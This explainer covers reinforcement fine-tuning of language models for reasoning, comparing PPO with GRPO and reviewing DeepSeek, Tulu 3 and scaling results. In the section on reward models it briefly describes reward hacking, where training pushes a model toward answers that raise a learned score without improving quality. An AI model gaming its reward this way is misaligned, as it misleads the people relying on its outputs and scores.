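# Reinforcement fine-tuning of large language models for reasoning: reported gains, limits, and PPO compared with group-based methods

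## How reinforcement fine-tuning works

Reinforcement fine-tuning further trains a pretrained language model on its own answers, weighted by a reward. The model writes several answers to a question, a scoring procedure grades them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the well-graded answers more likely and the badly graded ones less likely. Since 2024, laboratories have used it to build reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. It gets much of the credit for those models' progress in mathematics and programming, though whether it deserves that credit, and for which improvements, is disputed.

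A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the preceding text. Pretraining sets these probabilities by training the model to predict huge amounts of existing text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on example answers written by people or other models. Both methods need text for the model to imitate, whereas reinforcement fine-tuning needs only a way to tell good answers from bad ones after the model has written them.

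### The training loop

Each round of training starts with a batch of questions. The current model, called the policy because it is a rule for choosing the next token, writes one or more complete answers, or rollouts, to each question. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a number, its reward. The training program then calculates the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward. The advantage sets the direction and size of the update, which raises the probability of tokens in rollouts that did better than expected and lowers it for tokens in rollouts that did worse. The next round repeats the process with new answers from the updated policy.

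*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports training one model with 10,400 updates. Each update used 512 rollouts, 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The loop never gave that model a worked solution.

### From human preferences to checkable answers

The loop became standard for language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind its InstructGPT models, lays out three steps. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. For every pair of ranked answers the training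 minimized

−log σ( score of the preferred answer − score of the other ),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores thus stands for the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. In the last step OpenAI trained the language model against those scores on 31,000 prompts, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) and no further human labels.

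A reward model is a rough substitute for human judgment. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Training also pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates, which raise the score without improving quality. This is usually called reward hacking.

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often grade the answers instead. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open family of models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method. It keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function that gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known solutions and half instructions with constraints that code can check. *DeepSeek-R1* describes similar rules. The model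 puts its final answer in a box so that a program can compare it with the reference, and any code it submits has to pass a set of tests. A format reward of equal weight encourages the model to mark its reasoning separately from its answer. Proofs were excluded because their correctness is hard to determine automatically.

Wolfe notes in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* that plain string matching is not always enough to check an answer, because one correct answer can take several forms, and that some projects ask a language model to judge whether two answers agree. Using a model as the judge brings back some of the unreliability the verifier was supposed to remove.

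RLHF and training on verifiable rewards use the same training loop and differ only in the source of the reward. That source affects how the training can fail and which tasks it can cover, since a reward model can grade poems as well as tasks that have no unit test. It does not determine the algorithm. *Tulu 3* used PPO with a verifier. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now the algorithm most people associate with verifiable rewards, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the rewards came from a learned reward model. It is easy to mistake a gain from better rewards for a gain from a better algorithm.

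### The policy gradient

Both algorithms are based on the same formula for the slope of the average reward. Suppose the policy gives each possible answer y the probability π(y), and that answer earns the reward R(y). Training should raise the average reward, Σ π(y)R(y), whose slope with respect to the model's parameters is Σ ∇π(y)R(y). Because ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), this slope equals the average of R(y)∇log π(y) over answers sampled from the policy. A program can estimate that average from a few samples. It doesn't need the slope of the reward, so the reward can come from a test that only returns pass or fail.

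The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update breaks up into a push on each token. One can also subtract from the reward any number that does not depend on the answer. The average push stays the same, because probabilities always sum to one, but with a sensible choice of number the noise falls a great deal. What remains of the reward after the subtraction is an estimate of the advantage, and the policy gradient becomes

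g = average of Σₜ Âₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the token at position t, sₜ is everything before it, and Âₜ is the estimated advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the plain reading: a step in this direction should make better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. PPO and GRPO disagree mainly about how to obtain Âₜ.

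### PPO's clipped objective

Sampling answers is slow, so it pays to make several updates from one batch. After the first update, though, the batch is off-policy, meaning that it comes from a policy that differs from the one in training. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated updates on the same data often led to destructively large changes. Their remedy tracks, for each token, the ratio ρₜ between its probability now and its probability at the time of sampling, and maximizes the average of

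min( ρₜÂₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ ).

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε = 0.2 and a token had probability 0.10 under the old policy, the objective stops improving once the probability rises to 0.12 for a positive advantage or falls to 0.08 for a negative one. The objective uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms so that clipping doesn't prevent corrections when the policy has moved the wrong way. For example, if the token has a positive advantage but its probability has fallen to 0.05, the unclipped term is smaller, and raising the probability still improves the objective.

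The original tests of clipping used seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same method with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random. The clipping range ε varies more in language-model training. *Tulu 3* keeps it at 0.2, while *DeepSeek-R1* reports a value of 10 for one stage, which lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before clipping takes effect. Lambert notes in *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF and post-training that clipping only matters after the policy has changed, because with a single update per batch every ratio equals 1. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at a time and made 16 updates from them, so its later updates used answers from a slightly older version of the policy.

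### The critic and generalized advantage estimation

PPO normally computes advantages using a critic, a second network that predicts the remaining reward from the answer so far. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, distinguishes the critic, which scores partial answers and is updated as the policy changes, from a reward model, which scores complete answers and usually stays frozen. Training reduces the squared error between the critic's predictions and the returns computed from the rollouts.

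Write V(sₜ) for the critic's prediction just before token t. If the prediction jumps after the token, the token presumably helped. That gives a one-step estimate of its worth,

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is any reward that arrives at that token, usually zero until the last one. (The general formula also discounts later rewards; *Tulu 3*, for one, sets the discount to 1, which removes it.) Generalized advantage estimation adds up these steps with shrinking weights:

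Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the next change in the critic's prediction. This is pure bootstrapping, in which the critic's own later prediction replaces the actual outcome. The estimates vary little, but errors in the critic bias them, and more data does not remove that bias. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and Âₜ is the final reward minus V(sₜ). An inaccurate critic then does not bias the estimate, but the estimate is noisy because it includes the randomness of everything that came after the token.

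Most open implementations use λ = 0.95, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. This has nearly the same effect as λ = 1 in a short reply, but not in a long chain of reasoning. A hundred tokens before the end, the true reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and a few thousand tokens before the end its weight is practically zero. Training on the early part of a long answer therefore depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates. DeepSeek's own comparison on competition mathematics is consistent with this, since PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 and came close to it at 1.0.

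### GRPO

The critic is hard to train and also takes a lot of compute. The reward usually comes only at the last token, and the critic has to learn from it to predict the final reward at every position. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that this is even harder when the model revises its work midway, because the start of an answer may then be little help in predicting how it ends.

GRPO does without the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group as its own yardstick. Answer i with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

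Âᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards ),

and every token of the answer gets that same number. The rest is PPO. The same clipped expression applies to each token, and the objective in *DeepSeekMath* averages it over the tokens of an answer and then over the answers in the group. The two divisions, by the standard deviation and by the length of the answer, look harmless but bias the updates in ways that later work has criticized.

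If all answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the policy gradient. Computation spent on very easy and very hard questions is therefore mostly wasted. GRPO also does not distinguish good steps from bad ones within an answer when it uses only an outcome reward, which scores just the final answer. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a process reward, in which a trained model scores each step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores for its step and all later steps.

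### Eight answers, scored both ways

Suppose the policy is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5. Fifty are divisible by 2 and twenty by 5, but ten are divisible by both, so the answer is 60. The policy writes eight answers, of which two give 60 and six give 70 because they count the ten shared numbers twice. The two correct answers each receive a reward of 1, and the other six receive 0.

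The group mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. GRPO gives each correct answer (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, and the rare successes get three times the weight of the common failures. (Code that computes the standard deviation with seven in the denominator in place of eight arrives at +1.62 and −0.54.)

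A critic scores each answer separately, token by token. This example treats each piece below as one token and assumes the critic has learned that this policy answers 25% of such questions correctly. The critic's predictions are invented, but the advantages are calculated from them using the formula above.

| Piece of the answer | Critic's prediction before it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
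| Correct: "50" | 0.25 | +0.05 | +0.68 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| "+ 20" | 0.30 | +0.05 | +0.66 | +0.70 | +1.73 |
| "− 10" | 0.35 | +0.57 | +0.65 | +0.65 | +1.73 |
| "= 60" | 0.92 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +1.73 |
| Wrong: "50" | 0.25 | +0.05 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| "+ 20" | 0.30 | +0.05 | −0.28 | −0.30 | −0.58 |
| "= 70" | 0.35 | −0.33 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.58 |
| End of answer | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.58 |

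The two answers begin with the same tokens. With λ = 0, the critic gives these tokens the same small credit in both answers and assigns nearly all the positive or negative credit to the third piece, where one answer subtracts the overlap and the other does not. GRPO pushes the same opening up in one answer and down in the other, and these pushes average out only across many rollouts. The critic's column is more informative if the critic is right. If its value estimates had not reflected the missing subtraction, training with λ = 0 would have carried that error into the policy. The absolute sizes of the advantages mean little because PPO implementations commonly rescale them over the whole batch before use.

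### The KL penalty

Clipping limits how far the policy moves within one batch, but the policy can still drift slowly over thousands of batches. To limit this drift, most set-ups add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty compares the policy with a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement fine-tuning. In RLHF, it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are still meaningful.

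PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, in the amount β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the token. OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference model gave it 0.25, the charge is 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014. The charge enters the advantages through the critic. GRPO leaves the rewards alone and puts the penalty directly into the objective, using the estimate

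π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1,

which is never negative and is zero when the two models agree.

*DeepSeek-R1* argues that applying the penalty to the reward at each token may limit the length of answers, because PPO maximizes the total reward and longer answers accumulate more penalties. This is undesirable when the goal is long reasoning. DeepSeek has also weakened the penalty in its own work, from a coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* to 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. In the latter, the company also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slows the policy's drift but does not keep it close to its starting point.

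### What each method keeps in memory

PPO with a reward model needs four networks. Lambert estimates that each takes about 14 gigabytes of memory for a model with 7 billion parameters in 16-bit precision. GRPO removes the critic, and a rule-based verifier replaces the reward model.

| Source of the reward | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Policy, critic, reference model, reward model: about 56 GB | Policy, reference model, reward model: about 42 GB |
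| Rule-based verifier | Policy, critic, reference model: about 42 GB | Policy, reference model: about 28 GB |

These figures cover only the weights. The critic needs more memory than they suggest, because training it also requires storing gradients and optimizer state. However, the critic can be smaller than the policy. OpenAI initialized its critics from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even for a policy with 175 billion. GRPO saves memory by removing the critic, but it samples more answers per question: 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, whereas PPO can work with one. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), most open projects dropped critics after *DeepSeek-R1*, but strong results from newer critic-based methods have since revived interest.

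### Pass@1 and pass@k

Whether reinforcement fine-tuning appears to improve reasoning depends largely on the measure used. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Both are averaged over the problems in a test set.

Drawing exactly k answers per problem and counting successes gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

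pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. For the eight answers above, n = 8 and c = 2. Pass@1 comes to 0.25, and pass@4 to 1 − 15/70 = 0.79.

Estimating the chance of at least one success in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the observed success rate, gives 0.68 for k = 4, but this method's estimates are too low on average. (1 − p)ᵏ falls more steeply when p is small, so a sample that understates p raises the estimated chance of failure by more than an equal overstatement lowers it.

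Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the model's choices are. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since variety helps when only one of many answers has to be right. Pass@k also assumes an oracle that picks out the correct answer, so it doesn't measure what a user gets. One of Chen and colleagues' code-writing models solved 77.5% of problems when tests selected the best of 100 samples, but 44.5% when the model's own average log-probability determined the choice.

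### Three claims about reasoning

The claim that reinforcement fine-tuning improves reasoning can mean simply that each attempt by the model is more likely to be correct. The method targets this most directly, because with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is pass@1 on the training questions. A rise in pass@1 on new questions of the same kind would confirm this modest claim.

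The claim that training produces new abilities is stronger. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the "emergent development of advanced reasoning patterns", such as self-reflection and verification, which suggests that the model can now do what it could not do before. Pass@1 cannot establish this, because a model that always solves a quarter of the problems and never the rest has the same pass@1, 25%, as a model that solves every problem a quarter of the time. At k = 8, the first model still scores 25%, while the second scores 90%. Training the second model to be right every time would quadruple its pass@1, even though it could already solve every problem in some attempts. Researchers are therefore interested in large k. If the starting model fails a problem in hundreds of attempts and the trained model solves it, that is some evidence of a new ability.

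The training loop gives a reason to doubt that GRPO helps much with problems the policy rarely solves. If a policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers contains no correct one 98% of the time, and the policy then learns nothing from that group under GRPO. Progress on such problems would have to come from the rare groups that contain a correct answer or carry over from easier questions.

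Evidence that the gains extend to new math problems does not establish that they extend to more distant tasks, such as legal analysis. *DeepSeekMath* drew its reinforcement questions only from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems, and counted every other benchmark as out-of-domain. Those other benchmarks still tested mathematics, some in Chinese and some with the help of a programming tool. *Tulu 3* made the narrower claim that training improved the targeted skills while performance elsewhere held steady.

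## Gains reported by laboratories

Most of the evidence that reinforcement fine-tuning improves reasoning comes from the companies that train the models. Their technical reports give benchmark scores after the training and, in the better cases, before it. Comparing the two gives good evidence that a model improved but weaker evidence of why, because laboratories seldom train a second copy of the same model for equally long by another method.

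### DeepSeekMath

The run that introduced GRPO is easy to take apart, because DeepSeek published scores for every stage. The company took a model for writing code with 7 billion parameters and pretrained it on another 500 billion tokens, more than half of them from mathematical web pages. It then fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, and finally applied GRPO with a learned reward model. *DeepSeekMath* gives these results on GSM8K and MATH:

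| Point in training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Code model | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| After mathematical pretraining | 64.2% | 36.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| After GRPO | 88.2% | 51.7% |

GRPO added 4.9 points on MATH, the smallest gain of the three training stages. Supervised fine-tuning added 10.6 and the extra pretraining added 23.7. This comparison somewhat favors the earlier stages, because points are harder to gain as a score rises. On GSM8K, GRPO removed 31% of the remaining errors.

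All of the roughly 144,000 questions in the reinforcement stage came from the supervised fine-tuning data, so the model improved on questions whose solutions it had already trained on. The questions were all in English, but the score on CMATH, a Chinese test of school mathematics, still rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, which is short by later standards. Taking the most common answer among 64 samples from the finished model raised its MATH score to 60.9%, a bigger improvement than GRPO had made.

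### OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI credited its abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning but released it without describing the algorithm, reward or training data. DeepSeek reported that o1 scored 79.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o scored 9.3%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how else the two models differ, so the 70-point gap does not isolate the effect of reinforcement fine-tuning.

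DeepSeek disclosed far more about R1, its rival to o1, first in January 2025 and then in a version that *Nature* published later that year. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called the model "quite influential" among researchers. The central experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a purely pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained it using GRPO with only rule-based rewards, because it feared reward hacking with learned ones.

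*DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and that majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward favored length. Partway through training, in what the paper calls an "aha moment", the model suddenly began using the word "wait" often when rechecking its work.

Part of the curve reflects a higher limit on answer length. At update 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped. Presumably some of the earlier failures were answers that reached the limit before they were finished.

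The starting score of 15.6% is also a rather low bar. A model fresh from pretraining has not learned to answer questions in any particular form, so it may fail problems that it could solve with a little guidance. DeepSeek-V3, which is the same pretrained network after DeepSeek's ordinary fine-tuning, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024. Measured from there the gain is about 39 points instead of 62, which is still very large. (V3 is not a clean control either, since its own fine-tuning included some reinforcement learning.)

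R1-Zero beat V3 by 75.8% to 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but its results outside mathematics and science were mixed. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, compared with 58.6% for the pretrained model and 86.1% for V3. On Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing in several programming languages, R1-Zero scored 12.2% and V3 scored 49.6%. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single answer.

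Another concern is that the reasoning was already in the pretraining data. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it collected contained a lot of mathematics and code, and many answers written by OpenAI's models. It therefore repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before o1 and so could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 updates, this model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

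That makes imitation of o1 an unlikely explanation, but the starting model may still matter. DeepSeek's first attempts, on a different 7-billion-parameter model and on a 16-billion-parameter one, produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers got longer, these models began to repeat themselves. Perhaps the Qwen model succeeded at a similar size because it had already been specialized for mathematics.

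### The later stages of DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and it did poorly on general tasks, so DeepSeek built its released model, R1, in four stages. It first fine-tuned the pretrained model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then used reinforcement fine-tuning on reasoning questions, with an extra reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced accuracy. The third stage was a second round of supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, which added writing and other general tasks. The final reinforcement stage ran for 1,700 updates and combined rule-based rewards with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, though DeepSeek used the learned rewards for general tasks only in the last 400 updates.

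DeepSeek tested the model after each stage:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | First supervised stage | First reinforcement stage | Second supervised stage | Second reinforcement stage (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
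| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6% | 77.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

The first reinforcement stage seems to have improved mainly reasoning. Scores rose by 15 points on AIME and 6 on LiveCodeBench, while instruction following barely changed. The last stage mostly improved the model's handling of open-ended requests. It added only 1.7 points on AIME, about half a problem out of 30, but raised the contest-programming rating by 283.

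However, every column of the table, including the supervised ones, partly reflects reinforcement fine-tuning. The examples for the first supervised stage were R1-Zero's answers. DeepSeek filtered them for correctness, then had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style. The second supervised stage drew on the model from the preceding reinforcement stage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes how that model generated candidate answers and DeepSeek kept the best.

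The first supervised stage used thousands of rewritten answers to raise the pretrained model's AIME score from about 16% to 59%. A short round of imitation could therefore pass on much of what R1-Zero had learned over 10,400 updates.

### Training a small model directly or on a stronger model's answers

DeepSeek tested that kind of transfer by training two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters. One copy went through more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement fine-tuning on mathematics, code and science questions. The other received only distillation, which here meant supervised fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples from the R1 project.

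The distilled copy scored higher than the copy that learned from its own answers on every test: 72.6% to 47.0% on AIME 2024, 57.2% to 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, and 62.1% to 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score.

This result is a good reason to distill for anyone who has a small model and access to a strong one, but it is weaker evidence about the two methods themselves. DeepSeek could produce the distilled model's training data only because it had already put a model twenty times larger through reinforcement fine-tuning, and the comparison does not count that training. DeepSeek also stopped the distilled models after supervised fine-tuning, while noting that a reinforcement stage could improve them substantially. The experiment does establish that a 32-billion-parameter model can reason much better than it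 did after 10,000 updates on its own answers.

### Technical reports from 2026

Reinforcement fine-tuning is now a routine last stage, and recent reports describe it mostly as engineering. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a separate stage in training a model from the software company JetBrains. The company made two supervised versions, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length, and ran a variant of GRPO on each. The two runs share no weights, and the reasoning version trained on harder problems, including a set of long mathematics questions. JetBrains used programs to check every answer because, it says, noise from a learned reward model could overwhelm the training signal.

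Chinese laboratories have focused more on agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. Zhipu trained its agents for GLM-4.5 with outcome rewards and repeated rounds in which the model learned from its own outputs. *GLM-5* (2026) replaces this with asynchronous training, so that the policy can keep learning while long agent episodes are still running. Zhipu brought back a learned critic for the later GLM-5.2.

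Zhipu says the new algorithms contributed to GLM-5's results in real-world programming. They may well have, but their effect is hard to isolate. A new generation of a model usually brings new pretraining data, new supervised examples and often a different size, and laboratories rarely publish enough of the data for anyone to repeat the work with one component removed. A frontier model's score reflects the combined effect of all these components. Attributing a share of it to reinforcement fine-tuning requires at least the score just before that stage, and preferably also the score of a copy trained on something else with the same compute.

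### Performance as a function of compute

Some laboratory studies do hold the model and the data fixed and vary the reinforcement stage alone. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and some 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 updates they measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had held out of the same collection. They then fitted the pass rate R to the training compute C with an S-shaped curve:

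R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, the model has made half the gain at C_mid, 90% of it at three times that compute and 99% at ten times. Training beyond that point adds very little, and any substantial further gain would require a higher A.

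In the longest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours, the curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half. Three repetitions of a shorter run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so smaller differences mean little.

Khatri and colleagues used the fits to sort design choices into those that raise the ceiling and those that only help a model reach it sooner:

| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
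|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 | Not always faster |
| Different treatment of off-policy tokens (CISPO or GSPO in place of DAPO) | Much higher | CISPO somewhat faster than DAPO |
| Longer answers, 32,000 tokens in place of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| Generating answers continuously while training | About the same | Much faster |
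| Dividing advantages by a group's standard deviation, a batch's, or not at all | About the same | About the same |

DAPO, GSPO and CISPO are variants of GRPO. DAPO clips each token's probability ratio, with a looser limit for increases than for decreases. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer. CISPO caps the ratio and uses it only as a weight, so a token beyond the limit still contributes to the update. Arithmetic precision matters because the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio.

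Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Its fitted ceiling of 0.61 was higher than those of four published recipes, including one modeled on DeepSeek's GRPO.

The effect of each choice on the ceiling is less certain than the table suggests. The first comparisons ran for only about 4,000 GPU-hours, because some settings became unstable after that, so their ceilings are extrapolations. The team later reversed ScaleRL's choices one at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached nearly the same ceiling. Restoring DAPO's clipping, for instance, mainly reduced the steepness B from 2.01 to 1.77. The precision fix, which had raised the ceiling by 0.09 in the simpler recipe, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one. Apparently, several of these choices fix overlapping weaknesses,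 so a recipe needs only some of them to get most of the benefit.

The ceiling also applies only to problems like those in training. In runs with small batches, the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled. The ceiling depends heavily on the starting model, too. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model from Meta, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement compute that the smaller model used.

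Whether a ceiling is in sight at all is open to dispute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the flat part of the S-curve tends to appear only late in training, beyond what most projects can afford, and that several groups have instead used a simpler law,

R(C) = R₀ + b log(C/C_ref),

in which b and C_ref are constants and every doubling of compute adds the same amount. Both formulas fitted its data almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. Both also extrapolated reliably to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliably in programming and planning. Yet one formula levels off and the other never does. The straight line has to fail eventually, since a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, but a good fit to the early part of a run cannot tell a laboratory when.

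### Dividing a fixed budget

A laboratory also has to decide what to spend the compute on. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the budget as the total number of rollouts,

C = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × number of updates,

and ask which split gives the best model. They trained three models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. For the main experiments they sorted mathematics problems by how often the starting model solved them: 30% to 60% of the time for the easy set, and at most one time in sixteen for the hard set.

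The best number of rollouts per problem grew with the budget and then leveled off. Training with small groups of rollouts improved results quickly but then stalled, while training with large groups started slowly but reached better results. On the easy set, the useful maximum was around 512 rollouts, far more than the 16 that DeepSeek used for R1. It was lower on the hard set because very large groups use much of a limited budget on problems that the model still never solves, and it learns nothing from those. More updates on problems the model could solve worked better.

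This seems to contradict Khatri and colleagues, who found that the number of rollouts per problem hardly mattered. They tested only 8 to 32 rollouts and kept the total batch size fixed, so more rollouts per problem meant fewer problems per batch. They expected that differences might emerge with larger batches.

The benefit of extra rollouts depends on how difficult the problems are. Cheng and colleagues measured how often at least one of four answers was correct (pass@4) and how often all four were. On easy problems, large groups mainly helped the model get all four right. On hard problems, they mainly helped it get at least one right, so it solved problems it had previously missed. The same training can therefore appear to improve reliability or to extend the range of problems a model can solve, depending on which problems a laboratory chooses.

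Average scores also do not show losses on individual problems. Some problems in the easy set, which the starting model had solved at least 30% of the time, had a pass rate near zero after training. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem can hurt performance on another. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly. A model trained only on hard problems got considerably worse at easy ones, and mixing easy problems into the training set prevented most of that damage.

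## Checks on the reported gains

Laboratories mostly test their own models, often on a few dozen problems, and choose the prompts and sampling settings themselves. Since 2025, several groups have repeated such tests, mainly on small open models. Some published gains shrank to almost nothing, while others held up.

### Noise on small benchmarks

Suppose a model scores 50% in one attempt at a 30-problem AIME. The standard error of that score, which is the typical size of its random error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits this error into two parts. Data noise comes from the choice of problems, since another 30 might have suited the model better or worse. Prediction noise comes from the model's random choice of tokens, which can turn a right answer into a wrong one on the next attempt. If p is the model's chance of solving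 a given problem, the variance per problem is

variance of p across problems + average of p(1 − p),

where the first term is data noise and the second is prediction noise.

Averaging over many answers per problem shrinks only the second term, prediction noise. If the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, all 9 points come from the choice of problems (data noise), and averaging does nothing. If it solves every problem half the time, averaging removes nearly all the error. In an intermediate case, where its chances of solving each problem are spread evenly from 0 to 1, data noise contributes 5.3 points and prediction noise 7.5 (the variances add up, not the errors). Sampling 64 answers per problem then cuts prediction noise to 0.9 points but leaves data noise at 5.3. Data noise doesn't matter for a claim about these 30 problems alone, but it does for a claim about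 competition mathematics in general.

Comparing two models problem by problem, called a paired comparison, can detect smaller differences because both models face the same easy and hard problems, so much of the data noise cancels. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a difference of about 11 points for statistical significance. Pairing and averaging over several answers per problem reduce this to 2 to 4 points.

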